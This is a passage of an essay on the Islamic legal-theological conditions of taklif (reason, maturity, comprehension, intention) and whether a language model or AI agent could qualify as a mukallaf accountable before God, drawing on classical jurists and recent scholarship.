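# Taklif: the Islamic conditions of accountability before God, and whether an AI could meet them

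## What taklif is and who counts as a mukallaf

In Islamic theology and legal theory, *taklif* is God's imposition of duties on a creature that can earn reward or punishment by how it responds. A creature that has such duties and answers to God for them is a *mukallaf*. Most adult human beings are mukallafs; infants, cattle and stones are not. Asking whether a machine could be a mukallaf is a more precise way of asking whether it could sin or obey God. A creature can sin in this sense only if God has addressed a command to it and it was in a fit state to answer, so a wolf that does harm or a toddler who is cruel does not sin. Muslim jurists had to define that state to settle practical questions, such as whether a missed prayer counts against a man who slept through it and when a growing child must start to fast. They wrote their conditions with people in mind, but they stated many of them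 as abilities, so one can ask whether an AI system has them.

The systems in question are mostly language models, which are computer programs that use a very large network of adjustable numbers to produce text a fragment at a time. Developers set those numbers by training. The network predicts the next fragment in a huge amount of human writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment more likely next time. Further training strengthens the kinds of answer that people, other models or automatic checks score highly. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools (a web browser, a file system, a payment account) and run in a loop, so that it takes a step, receives the result and chooses another step towards a goal that someone has set. Engineers write parts of these systems by hand, including the training code, some standing instructions and the limits on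 the tools. But nobody writes out, line by line, how the model should answer a given question, and developers often learn what a model will do only by trying it.

### Four traditions

The scholars who worked out the conditions of taklif disagreed about several of them, often according to their school of *kalam* (Islamic rational theology).

The Mu'tazila, most prominent from the eighth century to the eleventh, held that acts are good or bad in themselves and that reason can recognise this before revelation. *Ghazali's Juristic Treatment of the Shari'ah Rules in al-Mustasfa* (Hammad, 1987) describes this view from an opponent's perspective. The Mu'tazila also held that justice obliges God to reward the mukallaf who obeys.

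The Ash'aris, named after Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari (d. 935 or 936), replied that an act becomes obligatory only because God commands it. They taught that God creates every human act and that the human being merely "acquires" it, a doctrine known as *kasb*.

The Maturidis follow Abu Mansur al-Maturidi of Samarkand (d. 944) and mostly belong to the Hanafi school of law. Their view of the duty to believe in God is close to that of the Mu'tazila. Drawing on a Hanafi textbook, Seedat (2013) explains in *Sex and the Legal Subject* that for the Mu'tazila reason itself makes belief a duty, while for the Maturidis reason leads to knowledge and the duty follows from that knowledge.

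The Twelver Shi'a, the majority in Iran, recognise twelve imams as the Prophet's rightful successors. According to WikiShia's *Religious Duty*, an encyclopedia article from within the tradition, their theologians agree with the Mu'tazila that God would never impose a duty beyond a creature's power, and hold that duties exist to benefit those who bear them.

### A burden around the neck

The word taklif comes from *kulfa*, hardship or burden, and the Ash'ari jurists built their definitions on this root. In Alaghbri's translation (*The Epistemology and Ethics of Taklif*, 2020), al-Baqillani (d. 1013) defined taklif as imposing on the servant something in which he finds burden and hardship. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) added that the commands do not follow what a person is naturally drawn to or repelled by. Alaghbri connects this with Ash'ari ethics: if nothing in human nature or in the acts themselves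 makes an act a duty, nobody could work out their duties alone, and someone has to impose them.

Jurists sort acts under five rulings: obligatory (*wajib*), recommended (*mandub*), permitted (*mubah*), disliked (*makruh*) and forbidden (*haram*). Omitting an obligatory act or committing a forbidden one exposes a person to punishment. Doing a recommended act or avoiding a disliked one earns reward, but failing to do so brings no punishment. A permitted act brings neither reward nor punishment.

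Scholars disagreed about which of the five categories of act count as taklif. Al-Baqillani included recommended and disliked acts as well as strict duties. A later Ash'ari, al-Juwayni (d. 1085), reports his definition in *al-Burhan fi Usul al-Fiqh*, a work of legal theory: taklif is a summons to anything that involves burden. A voluntary prayer at night would seem to qualify, since getting up for it is tiring even though it isn't required. Al-Juwayni preferred a narrower definition, *binding* someone to what involves burden, because he thought the word implies imposing a burden without giving a choice, whereas a recommendation leaves the choice open. But he called the disagreement close to a quarrel over wording. He was harsher on Abu Ishaq al-Isfara'ini, who had counted even permitted acts as taklif because a Muslim must believe them to be permitted. Al-Juwayni considered this a plain mistake,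 because the duty to believe belongs in the category of obligation.

Al-Baqillani and al-Juwayni's disagreement reappears in a later section of the *Burhan*, on whether God really *commands* a recommended act. Al-Baqillani argued by elimination that he does. Performing such an act is obedience, but God's willing it is not enough to make it so, since on Ash'ari principles God may command Zayd to obey without willing that he do so. God must therefore have commanded the act. Al-Juwayni answered that a request from one who has the right to make it is enough for obedience, and that not every request is a command, since people say "I urged you, I did not order you." He thought the question made no substantive difference.

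For ordinary believers he is probably right, because anyone to whom God recommends things is also someone whom God obliges. The definitions give different results only for a creature that God encouraged to do good but never threatened with punishment. Al-Juwayni's wording would exclude it from taklif, while al-Baqillani's would seem to include it. Neither considers such a creature, but the case could be relevant to a machine that nobody has found a way to punish.

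### Taklif as speech

A duty of this kind comes to a person as speech, which the jurists call *khitab* (address). They define a ruling (*hukm*) as God's address concerning the acts of mukallafs. Al-Amidi (d. 1233), whom Alaghbri quotes, defined address in a way that also fits ordinary conversation, as an utterance in words with an agreed meaning, by which the speaker intends to produce understanding in someone able to understand. Al-Ghazali held that being understood is a condition of address. This condition applies even when God is the speaker. The Ash'ari jurists conclude that a listener who cannot understand has not been addressed and therefore is not under taklif.

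In Hammad's account, al-Ghazali locates God's address in the Qur'an and in the Sunna, the Prophet's sayings and example. Passages that describe God's attributes or tell of earlier nations are not rulings, because they do not give anyone's acts a legal status. Rulings apply to acts, not things, so when the Qur'an forbids carrion, it forbids eating it. An angel, a prophet, a ruler or a scholar may pronounce a rule, but only God originates one, and people have a duty to obey the others only where God has imposed it. It follows, though al-Ghazali had no occasion to say so, that a developer's instructions to an AI model are not taklif, however reliably the model follows them. A model that refuses to help with fraud because of its training has complied with a company, and whether it could also obey God is a separate question.

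Jurists divide the address into two kinds. The address that imposes duties (*khitab al-taklif*) places a mukallaf's act under one of the five rulings. The address that attaches consequences (*khitab al-wad'*, literally "positing") makes one thing the cause, condition or impediment of another, and determines whether a contract is valid or void. The sun's passing its highest point is the cause of the noon prayer, and ritual purity is a condition of praying it validly. Puberty also belongs to the second kind, as a condition on which duties depend.

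The difference matters because an act can have legal consequences even when whoever did it has no duties. Al-Zarkashi (d. 1392) gives the example of a child or an animal that destroys something, where the guardian or the owner must compensate for the loss. Drunkenness is a harder case. Al-Juwayni denied that a drunk man is under taklif while drunk, because he cannot understand the address and nobody can intend to comply with what he does not understand. Some jurists objected that the law treats certain words and acts of a drunk man as though he were sober. Al-Juwayni saw no difficulty in this, since the law may declare anything valid or invalid, and the only impossibility is directing a command at someone who cannot understand it. Extending this reasoning to software, a purchase made by an AI agent could be valid, and its errors could create debts for somebody, without the agent being a mukallaf.

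### Legal capacity and the dhimma

The jurists used the concept of *ahliyya*, or legal capacity, to describe the position of someone like a newborn, who can inherit a house but cannot pray. *Ahliyya* has two forms.

Capacity for obligation (*ahliyyat al-wujub*) is fitness to hold rights and owe duties, and every human being has it from birth. Capacity to act (*ahliyyat al-ada'*) makes a person's own deeds count, and it grows over time. *The Legally Accountable Person* (Mahmood 2025) describes this growth in four stages: a foetus has limited rights, an infant has rights that a guardian manages, a discerning child (usually from about seven) can perform some acts validly, and an adult of sound mind is fully responsible.

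The Hanafi textbook that Seedat translates, the *Nur al-Anwar* of the Mughal scholar Mulla Jiwan, divides the capacity to act into two abilities. One is the ability to understand a command, which depends on reason, and the other is the ability to carry it out, which depends on the body. Capacity is complete only when both abilities are complete. Jiwan therefore assigns deficient capacity to a discerning child, who has a promising mind but a weak body, and to an adult with a mental disability, who may have a strong body but a weak mind. He then discusses nineteen impediments that can reduce or suspend capacity. Eleven come from nature or from God, including minority, insanity, forgetfulness and sleep. People bring the other eight on themselves or meet them in the course of life, as with drunkenness, ignorance and coercion.

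Rights and debts also need something to attach to, even while their holder is asleep or too young to know of them. They attach to the *dhimma*, a legal standing in the person that a modern lawyer might call legal personality. Jiwan derives it from the covenant in the Qur'an (7:172), in which God asked the descendants of Adam, before their earthly lives, "Am I not your Lord?", and they said yes. He reasons that by acknowledging God as Lord, they accepted his laws, so every child is born with a dhimma already fit for rights and duties. Seedat adds that God offered the covenant to all of creation and only humanity accepted it.

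A being can fall outside taklif because of what it cannot do or because of what it is, and the difference matters greatly for AI. Al-Ghazali, as Hammad reads him, excludes animals and inanimate objects because they cannot understand a command and therefore cannot intend to comply with it. This reason would not exclude a machine that did understand. But al-Ghazali also makes being a living human the essential requirement of capacity for obligation, which no gain in understanding could supply. Jiwan's covenant is at least as strict, since a machine is not among the descendants of Adam who answered. The boundary cannot be humanity alone, however, because Muslim theologians generally count the jinn, unseen creatures whom the Qur'an also addresses, as mukallafs. Neither jurist was ruling on machines. Still, two people who agree on everything a language model can do can reach opposite answers if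 one argues from al-Ghazali's remark about understanding and the other from Jiwan's covenant.

### The lifted pen

The best-known text on who is exempt is a hadith, a report of the Prophet's words. In *Sunan Abi Dawud 4403*, Ali ibn Abi Talib relates from him that the actions of three people go unrecorded: a sleeper until he wakes, a boy until he reaches puberty and a lunatic until he comes to reason. Hadith Unlocked, an online collection, stays closer to the Arabic in its translation of al-Tirmidhi's version: "The pen has been lifted from three." This pen writes down a person's deeds for judgement.

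Each "until" in the hadith implies a condition. The lunatic's implies reason, the boy's implies maturity, and the sleeper's implies something like present awareness, since a sleeping man may be sane and old enough but still cannot take in a command. The wording varies between versions. In one from Ahmad ibn Hanbal's collection, also on Hadith Unlocked, the Arabic exempts the child until he *has reason* and does not mention puberty. Abu Dawud notes a transmission that adds a feeble-minded old man. The first variant leaves some room to ask whether maturity is a separate condition or only a sign that the child has reason. The second suggests that the three are examples of a wider class, which is how jurists treated them in practice. Al-Juwayni, for example, excluded the drunk and the forgetful from taklif because they cannot understand, even though the hadith does not name them.

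HadeethEnc, another online collection, explains the hadith as saying that accountability binds all the children of Adam except these three. Since these are exceptions to a rule about human beings, a machine does not come under the rule just because it is missing from the list.

The remaining conditions come from the idea of taklif itself. If taklif is an address, the address has to reach the person, and al-Juwayni held that rational beings are under no ruling before revelation comes. If its point is obedience, the person has to be able to intend to obey. Free choice is the condition on which the schools divide most sharply. The Mu'tazila denied that God could charge a man with an act of worship that someone is forcing him to perform, while al-Juwayni saw no obstacle, because the man can still understand and comply. The jurists' own lists vary in length and emphasis accordingly:

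| Author or group | What the mukallaf must have | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Baqillani (Ash'ari) | Reason, discernment, the ability to receive and know matters of worship, and the ability to intend the specific act | Alaghbri |
| Al-Juwayni (Ash'ari) | The ability to do what God asks, and understanding of the address | Al-Juwayni |
| Al-Ghazali (Ash'ari) | Understanding of the command, and reason, with maturity as its outward sign | Hammad |
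| Al-Amidi (Ash'ari) | Reason and comprehension of taklif, with puberty as the criterion | Alaghbri |
| Mulla Jiwan (Hanafi, close to the Maturidis) | Reason and a capable body, with puberty as the legal mark of reason | Seedat |
| Twelver Shi'i jurists | Intellect, puberty and ability; some add awareness | WikiShia |

Ability is the least settled condition. According to WikiShia, the Ash'aris hold that God can oblige people to do what is beyond them. Al-Juwayni agreed that al-Ash'ari's principles lead to this conclusion but rejected it, because someone who knows that a thing is impossible cannot genuinely demand it. Ash'ari jurists focus far more on the mukallaf's mind than on the power to carry out the act, which Alaghbri attributes to their belief that God creates the act in any case. Jiwan requires a body as well as a mind. He does not apply his division to machines, but under it a language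 model on a server would have deficient capacity to act at best, whatever its reasoning, because it has nothing with which to bow or fast. Al-Baqillani's list does not rule the model out on this ground, so an inquiry that followed it would have to begin with whether the model has reason.

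## Reason and maturity

Al-Baqillani set a low standard for reason (*'aql*). In Alaghbri's translation, he defines 'aql as a portion of necessary knowledge that only rational beings have. His examples are that opposites cannot coincide, that whatever we know of either exists or does not, and that two is more than one. He concludes that anyone who knows such things is rational and a mukallaf. That conclusion is loosely worded, since his own list of conditions also includes discernment and the ability to intend.

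In kalam, "necessary" knowledge is what people know without having to work it out and cannot argue themselves out of, whereas acquired knowledge comes from reflection. Al-Baqillani's definition of 'aql therefore does not require learning or cleverness, and a shepherd who cannot read meets it in full.

Al-Juwayni defined reason in two ways. In *al-Irshad*, his handbook of theology, he defined it as the knowledge that rational people always have and the non-rational lack, namely that possible things are possible and impossible things are impossible. In the *Burhan*, he called it a disposition that makes knowledge possible but is not itself knowledge. The difference is roughly that between seeing certain objects and having eyesight. Al-Juwayni knew that the word 'aql (reason) had several senses, and he explained in the *Irshad* that he was describing only the one that matters for taklif, the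 reason people need in order to know what they will have to answer for.

The theologians' examples come from logic and arithmetic, but the jurists had a more practical ability in mind. When they list the conditions of taklif, they nearly always write 'aql and *tamyiz* (discernment) together. Alaghbri takes this pairing to show that reason in jurisprudence meant the capacity to tell what is real from what is not, and benefit from harm. *Tamyiz* does add something to 'aql, since a toddler may see that two dates are more than one without knowing that lamp oil is harmful to drink.

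Mulla Jiwan, a Hanafi, commented on a short text by al-Nasafi, who based legal capacity on reason because nobody can understand an utterance without it. Jiwan added a ranking of people by their reason. According to Seedat, it puts prophets and saints first, followed by scholars and the wise, then the general public and the nobles, and finally country people and women. Seedat points out that Jiwan gives no legal ground for this order and that it follows social authority. The ranking shows how easily estimates of other people's minds can follow their place in society. It does not affect who is a mukallaf, since being a woman or a villager is not among Jiwan's nineteen impediments. Reason is a threshold in this system. If the same held for machines, which Jiwan never considered, an AI far more intelligent than any human would not be more accountable because of its intelligence.

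### Knowing that two is more than one

A language model can state all of al-Baqillani's truths on request, and it can do much more with them. In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that their system FunSearch had found a larger "cap set" (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known. In FunSearch, a language model writes programs and an automatic checker keeps the best ones. Models have advanced considerably since then. If today's best models lack 'aql, it is not because they are bad at arithmetic or logic.

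But al-Baqillani required knowledge, not just correct statements. A pocket calculator can correctly subtract one from two, and nobody concludes that it has reason. Al-Juwayni says in the *Irshad* that rational people do not share this knowledge with anything non-rational. If showing the right answer counted as knowing it, calculators would share the knowledge, and it would no longer distinguish rational beings from the rest. Anyone who keeps this definition therefore has to deny that correct output is enough for knowledge.

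Stating the truth isn't required either. The shepherd has probably never said that opposites cannot coincide, but he shows that he knows it by letting it guide what he expects and rules out. When he fails to find a lost sheep in one valley, he looks in the next, because he takes it for granted that the sheep cannot be both there and not there.

By this measure a model does much better than a calculator. A long proof depends on the principle of non-contradiction throughout, and when the theorem is new the model cannot be repeating a proof it was trained on. So if using a truth reliably in fresh reasoning is a way of knowing it, a model that proves new theorems has at least the mathematical part of al-Baqillani's 'aql. He never had to say whether such use is knowledge or only a sign of it, because in people the two occur together.

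There is also reason to doubt that models have necessary knowledge. Such knowledge should be steady, and al-Juwayni says that rational people are never without it, but models are less steady than that. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), an evaluation of language models on Islamic law, reports that they accept false premises. If a user asks a model to argue that one is more than two, it often will. Neither fact is decisive. Accepting a false premise about inheritance law is not the same as denying a self-evident truth, and people also go along with mistaken questions or defend absurd positions for fun. Statements alone, right or wrong, don't prove whether the knowledge is there. The objection is more serious for theologians who held that only a living thing can know, since no performance would then be enough to show that a model knows anything.

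Al-Juwayni's other definition, reason as a disposition, looks easier for a machine to meet, since training leaves a model disposed to solve problems it has not seen before. However, the disposition he describes is one that makes knowledge possible, so the question of whether a machine can have knowledge remains. Alaghbri also describes it as a human disposition. If al-Juwayni meant that strictly, the definition excludes machines, but it also excludes the jinn, whom Islam holds accountable.

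Discernment raises a different difficulty. A model can identify poisonous mushrooms and unfair contracts, but children show discernment mainly in what they do for themselves, such as pulling a hand away from a fire or refusing a bad swap. An AI agent with a payment account also accepts and refuses offers, but it normally weighs benefit and harm to its user. The jurists' phrase does not specify whose benefit a discerning being must recognise, probably because the answer was clear for children. Children also tend to acquire logical sense and practical sense over the same years, which helps explain why jurists could treat 'aql and tamyiz almost as one condition. A model that can discover new mathematics might still make a foolish purchase, so a jurist would need to examine the two abilities separately.

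### The spiritual intellect and the heart

Some contemporary Muslim scholars think this comparison rests on a mistaken premise. Muammar and Azlan (2025), in *The Question of Intelligence in the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the intellect is a spiritual substance, which no arrangement of matter can produce. They rely on al-Ghazali's *Revival of the Religious Sciences* and on the Malaysian philosopher Syed Muhammad Naquib al-Attas. According to al-Ghazali, as they read him, "intellect", "heart", "soul" and "spirit" name a single entity with several functions. It is called intellect when it acquires knowledge, and heart when it holds knowledge and rules the body. It cannot work without the brain, and the brain needs it, but the two are distinct. Al-Attas adds that the intellect grasps universals, such as justice, and forms meanings. Muammar and Azlan contrast this with collecting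 and processing information, which they accept machines do remarkably well.

They conclude that the "intelligence" in artificial intelligence is a metaphor. People say an aeroplane flies, but it needs a pilot and fuel from outside and does not fly by its own will as a bird does. Likewise, a machine is not intelligent just because it performs tasks that require intelligence in people. They argue that agency makes a human being a mukallaf, and that agency comes from intellect and consciousness. A machine has neither, so in their view it is not accountable for anything.

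Part of their case depended on what AI could do in June 2025. They wrote that AI had failed to generalise, to reason rationally or to carry reasoning from one field to another, and that seventy years of unsolved obstacles pointed to a dead end. This part was out of date by July 2025, when language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Their central claim survives, because they hold that people can learn the nature of the intellect only from revelation, with reason and observation in a supporting role. On that view, a machine could outdo every living mathematician and still have no intellect, which also means that AI's earlier failures were weak evidence that it lacked one.

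The aeroplane is an imperfect comparison, since it really does fly. In their account it lacks a will of its own, which has more to do with free choice than with reason. The "Chinese room", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle that they also use, is more relevant to reason. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for handling Chinese documents. His results satisfy the people outside, but he understands none of the Chinese. He could produce "two is more than one" in perfect Chinese without knowing that he had said anything about numbers. Searle meant this to apply to any computer program, however capable, so a program that is better at mathematics does not answer his argument. Critics have long replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that his ignorance doesn't settle whether the whole system understands.

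For taklif, though, the main question is which sense of 'aql the condition uses. Al-Juwayni warned that the word has several. Al-Ghazali's *Revival* explains what the intellect is, while al-Baqillani's definition specifies what an accountable person must know. Muammar and Azlan move from al-Ghazali's account to al-Baqillani's definition without arguing that the two match. They could reply that only a spiritual substance can know anything, and al-Ghazali may well have agreed. But al-Baqillani's definition does not include that premise, so it excludes machines only if someone adds it. Muammar and Azlan also describe the intellect as unique to human beings, although they note earlier that the Qur'an presents the jinn as moral agents too. If jinn have intellects, then an intellect does not require a human body.

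In *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, Abdelnour (2025) accepts that AI increasingly matches and even surpasses human cognitive abilities. He argues that it can imitate the work of the intellect but cannot truly understand, because it lacks a heart (*qalb*), which in Islamic thought is a centre of knowledge and moral judgement as well as feeling. He cites a verse about those who "have hearts with which they do not understand" (7:179) and another in which revelation comes down upon the Prophet's heart (26:194). In his view, modern thought since Descartes has wrongly moved all understanding into the mind and then measured the mind by computation, where AI is strong.

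Progress in AI weakens this position less, because it never depended on machines performing poorly. Abdelnour also reports a related argument by Yusuf Çelik, who draws on the mystic Ibn al-'Arabi (d. 1240). Çelik expects AI to surpass human beings in intelligence and power, but he holds that humans are distinct in their ability to respond to God's love through vulnerability and moral struggle.

The heart in this sense is less clearly a condition of taklif. The people in verse 7:179 have hearts, fail to understand with them, and are bound for hell. If understanding with the heart were the 'aql that makes someone accountable, they would be excused for lacking it, as infants are. They seem to have owed God this understanding and withheld it. Abdelnour could answer that accountability requires only the capacity to understand, whether or not one uses it, and that a machine has no such capacity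 to neglect. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on whether a machine could have a heart, and he assumes that machines by their nature could not. The verse also makes it harder to confine the heart to humans, because it includes jinn among those who have one.

### Judging reason by speech and conduct

The best reply to both arguments is that jurists judged whether a person was rational by what the person said and did, not by examining their spiritual substance. One of the Hanafi definitions of insanity that Alaghbri quotes describes a disruption in the "consistent stream of rational action and speech".

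Saadia Yacoob's *Beyond the Binary*, a study of legal personhood in Hanafi law, shows that jurists separated the stages of childhood by what a child could demonstrate rather than by age. A discerning child grasped the difference between benefit and harm. Children showed *rushd*, the sound judgement needed to manage property, through trade. The Hanafi jurist al-Kasani (d. 1191) allowed a guardian to withhold a child's wealth until the child showed *rushd*. Hanafis also let a discerning child buy and sell with the guardian's consent to gain experience, though other Sunni jurists disagreed.

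If coherent speech and sensible dealing are enough to show that a nine-year-old can discern, they should arguably count as some evidence of discernment in a model that speaks more coherently than the child. One could also apply the jurists' own test to an AI agent by giving it a small budget and seeing how it trades. No classical author proposed this, but it would extend their method without changing it.

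The reply is weak because evidence of reason is different from reason itself. Jurists already expected human children to become rational and wanted to know how far a particular child had developed. Speech was good evidence because in children it normally reflects understanding. Even in humans it could mislead, since a sleeper may mutter a true sentence and the hadith of the lifted pen still exempts him. Developers train language models on human writing, so the models learn to produce the signs by which people recognise reason in one another. Those signs are therefore weaker evidence in a model than in a child. *IslamicLegalBench* treats fluent output as weak evidence when it says that models cannot have "authentic understanding".

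Imitation does not explain the cap set that FunSearch found, however, because nobody had written it down for the model to copy. New mathematics is therefore better evidence of reason than fluent conversation about right and wrong, although such conversation is closer to what the jurists cared about. If the jurists' practice is the actual standard, some models have 'aql, at least in al-Baqillani's narrow sense, but the question can be left open if the practice is a way of detecting reason in human beings.

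### Puberty as a sign

Jurists could question a child, but they used puberty (*bulugh*, literally "reaching") to decide when taklif begins. In a passage that Alaghbri translates, al-Amidi explained that reason in a child is hidden and appears gradually, and that there is no measure for recognising when it is complete, so the lawgiver appointed puberty as its sign and exempted the child until then to make things easy.

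Al-Amidi did not think that puberty produces reason. According to Alaghbri, the Ash'ari jurists accepted that a child might have enough reason for taklif before puberty. Jiwan, a Hanafi, similarly writes that the Legislator chose puberty because that is when reason "most often" matures. The law therefore treats puberty as an approximate sign of mature reason, so a brilliant child of ten has no duties yet, even though a slow but sane adult has all of them. This is unfair in some cases, but it means nobody has to examine every child's mind.

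The physical signs of maturity are much the same across the schools. For boys, the Hanafi textbook that Seedat uses lists nocturnal emission, ejaculation and making a woman pregnant, and for girls menstruation, nocturnal emission and pregnancy. Twelver jurists, and some Sunnis, also count coarse pubic hair. If no sign appears, a fixed age applies, which varies widely between schools. The Sunni ages below come from *Irsyad al-Fatwa Series 230*, a Malaysian legal opinion from the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office. The majority Twelver ages come from *At-Taklif [imposition of Obligation] and its Conditions*, an introduction for believers, and the minority view from Iqra Online's *Legal Age of Bulugh for Girls*.

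| School or jurist | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Shafi'is, Hanbalis, and Abu Yusuf among the Hanafis | 15 lunar years | 15 lunar years |
| Abu Hanifa | 18 | 17 |
| Malikis | 18, with other opinions from 15 to 19 | Menstruation, pregnancy or pubic hair |
| Twelver Shi'a, majority | 15 lunar years | 9 lunar years |
| Twelver Shi'a, some modern jurists | 15 lunar years | Menstruation or 13 |

Fifteen lunar years are about fourteen and a half solar years, according to WikiShia. The main evidence for that age is a report from Ibn Umar, a companion of the Prophet. The Prophet turned him away when he came to fight at the battle of Uhud at fourteen, but accepted him a year later at the battle of the Trench. Al-Shafi'i added that the Prophet had rejected seventeen companions at fourteen and later accepted them at fifteen. In the version that the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office quotes, Ibn Umar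 says that the Prophet did not regard him as having reached puberty the first time. This connects the report to maturity, though being fit for battle is not obviously the same as being rational. Abu Hanifa relied on a different text, the command not to touch an orphan's property, except in the best way, until the orphan "reaches maturity" (17:34). Some authorities put that maturity at eighteen, and Abu Hanifa set the age a year lower for girls because they develop earlier.

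According to most Twelver jurists, a girl of ten with no physical signs of puberty already owes the daily prayers, while according to Abu Hanifa she may not owe them for another seven years. The two sides disagreed about which texts to follow, and neither based its age limit on a study of children's reasoning. That makes sense if al-Amidi was right that the lawgiver appoints the sign.

### The discerning child

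Between infancy and puberty, a child can understand things but is not yet a mukallaf. Hanafi jurists judged whether such a child's act was valid by asking whether it could harm the child. In Jiwan's scheme, as Seedat reports it, a discerning child may accept a gift, which brings only benefit. The child cannot divorce a wife or free a slave, because these acts bring a definite loss. A sale could bring gain or loss, so its validity depends on the guardian's opinion.

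Religious acts caused more disagreement. Al-Nasafi held that a discerning child's faith is valid even though the child has no duty to believe, and he noted that his opponents rejected this. Jiwan explains that duties arise from a command, and the hadith of the lifted pen removes the command from the child. Twelver authors reach a similar conclusion about worship. According to *At-Taklif [imposition of Obligation] and its Conditions*, God accepts and rewards a minor's good deeds, provided the child understands the act and the intention behind it. After puberty, the same child must pay for any property he damaged earlier. WikiShia adds that most Twelver jurists let children carry out certain legal acts, such as making a will, from the age of eight or ten.

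This is probably the closest thing in classical law to a machine that reasons but has no maturity, although the comparison appears in none of these works. Some of the machine's acts would have legal effect, a responsible adult would have to approve the risky ones, and it could not sin. Many companies already treat their AI agents roughly this way, letting them draft a contract but requiring a person to sign it.

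The comparison fails on one important point, because Jiwan's discerning child has had a *dhimma* since birth and so can already own the gift and owe the damages. The child lacks only a full capacity to act, which normally comes with time. A machine would be able to act without having a *dhimma* to hold rights or debts, and it would not acquire one with time.

### Could a machine have another sign?

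A machine will never reach puberty. Whether that matters depends on what puberty does in al-Amidi's argument.

If puberty is only evidence of reason, other evidence might replace it. The law already allows one replacement, since a boy who shows no physical signs of puberty becomes a mukallaf at a fixed age. Age works for human beings because children develop as they get older. It would be useless for a machine, because a copy of a language model could sit on a disk for fifteen lunar years without becoming any more rational.

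Al-Amidi's reasons for needing a sign also apply only partly to a machine. A child's reason develops unseen, and no judge could test every child every month. Engineers can put thousands of questions to a model before they release it, and they can repeat the test on identical copies. Al-Amidi also explains the exemption as a way of making things easy for children, but a machine that had full reason from its first day of use would have had no childhood, and it is not obvious why it should receive a child's concession. The Qur'an contains something like a precedent in Adam, who receives a prohibition in the garden and whom Muslims generally believe God created as an adult. The usual signs of puberty describe human bodies, so they would not obviously fit the jinn either. These cases suggest that puberty is the sign for human children and not a requirement for every possible mukallaf.

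A strong objection to this line of thought is that once the lawgiver has appointed a sign, duty depends on the sign itself and not only on what it indicates. Jurists did not impose duties on a brilliant ten-year-old, even when they could see that the child was rational. They classed puberty under the divine address that attaches legal consequences, and al-Ghazali held that only God originates such rules. On this view, an engineer who announced that a model becomes accountable when it passes a certain test would be inventing a religious ruling.

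Human authorities set ages of majority for purposes other than deciding when someone becomes accountable to God. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office prefers eighteen to fifteen, especially for the support of orphans, because younger people in Malaysia usually cannot provide for themselves. It was choosing between positions that earlier jurists had already defended. Before the 1979 revolution, Iran's Civil Code set the age at eighteen for both sexes, according to the Encyclopaedia Iranica, and anyone younger lacked the legal capacity to manage an estate. A state could similarly require AI agents to pass a test before they may trade. Such a rule would settle whether their contracts are valid but not whether God holds them to account, just as the Iranian code did not decide when a boy had to begin his prayers.

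A jurist could try analogy, the usual method for extending a ruling to a new case that shares its rationale. He might argue that puberty marks the likely presence of reason, so whatever marks reason in a machine should have the same effect. Jurists disagreed about whether analogy can establish conditions as well as rulings, so some would reject the argument on that ground. The others would ask how he knew that his sign was reliable. Jurists could rely on puberty because people had watched many children grow up and knew that reason usually arrives at about that time. There is no comparable group of machines already known to be rational against which to check a new sign. The jurist would first have to establish by some other means that machines have reason, which is the kind of inquiry a sign was meant to make unnecessary.

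## Understanding the command and intending to obey

Ash'ari jurists also required comprehension (*fahm*) and intention (*qasd*, usually called *niyya* in acts of worship), because a person with sound reason may still fail to understand God's command, or may do the commanded act without intending to obey. Alaghbri counts comprehension among the conditions they stressed most, and thinks it could easily include reason and maturity.

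### Al-Ghazali's chain

Al-Ghazali linked these conditions in *al-Mustasfa*, which Hammad calls his last and greatest work of law. In Alaghbri's translation, al-Ghazali says that taklif requires obedience, that obedience requires an intention to comply, and that a person cannot have this intention without knowing what they intend and understanding the taklif.

It begins with obedience because a command usually asks for more than a result. A man who eats nothing all day because he is ill and has no appetite has done, outwardly, what a fasting man does, but he has not complied with anything. For his hunger to count as obedience, he would have to go without food because God told him to. (People can fulfil some duties, such as repaying a debt, without any such intention.)

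To intend an act, a person must also know what the act is. Al-Ghazali requires knowing it well enough to distinguish it from other acts. The noon and afternoon prayers, for example, each normally have four cycles of the same movements, so an onlooker who did not know the hour could not tell which one a man was praying. The two differ partly in which prayer he means to perform.

A person must also know that God commands the act, because otherwise he could intend to pray but not to obey by praying. Obeying therefore requires two intentions, one to do the particular act and one to do it as obedience. An actor who performs the noon prayer for a film has only the first.

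Each link is necessary for the one before it but does not guarantee it. Someone may understand the command perfectly and still refuse to pray. His lack of intention to obey does not exempt him from taklif, since refusing is what makes him a sinner. Taklif must therefore presuppose the *ability* to form the intention, which is how al-Baqillani puts it in his list of conditions. A machine that never intended to obey God would not be exempt for that reason alone.

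### What the listener must grasp

According to al-Amidi, comprehension requires the listener to understand that the speech is a command or a prohibition, that it carries reward and punishment, that it comes from God, that God must be obeyed, and what sort of act he has commanded. Al-Amidi calls these the details of the address and distinguishes them from a basic grasp of speech.

Al-Amidi grants the basic grasp to an insane person and to an infant who cannot yet discern. A two-year-old who hears "come and pray" may well come. Al-Amidi then likens both of them to an object or a beast, because they miss the details of the address as completely as a stone or a cow misses all speech. On his view they still have the basic grasp, which the stone and the cow lack.

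Al-Amidi argues that someone who understands a command's basic meaning but not its details is also not subject to taklif, because the purpose of taklif depends as much on the details. A two-year-old who comes when his mother calls may have obeyed her, but he cannot have obeyed God, because he has no idea of God. Al-Amidi allows one exception, for theologians who think God may impose what a creature is unable to do.

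A discerning child understands more but still does not fully understand that God exists, that he speaks and imposes worship, or that a truthful messenger conveys his words. The Prophet nevertheless told parents to order their children to pray at seven. Al-Amidi answers that this order comes from the guardian, not from God. The guardian can command the child because the child knows him and understands what he says. The child's prayer can thus be obedience to his father without yet being obedience to God. A machine that follows religious instructions from the people who run it might be in a similar position, though al-Amidi was discussing only children.

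A person can meet this standard without being a scholar. *Explanation of Al-Mu'tamad in the Principles of Jurisprudence*, a commentary on a legal textbook in verse, requires the mukallaf to be able to understand the evidence for a duty, either directly from the text or by asking and learning. A farmer who has never studied law meets the condition if he can ask and learn from someone who has.

### The sleeper, the heedless and the drunk

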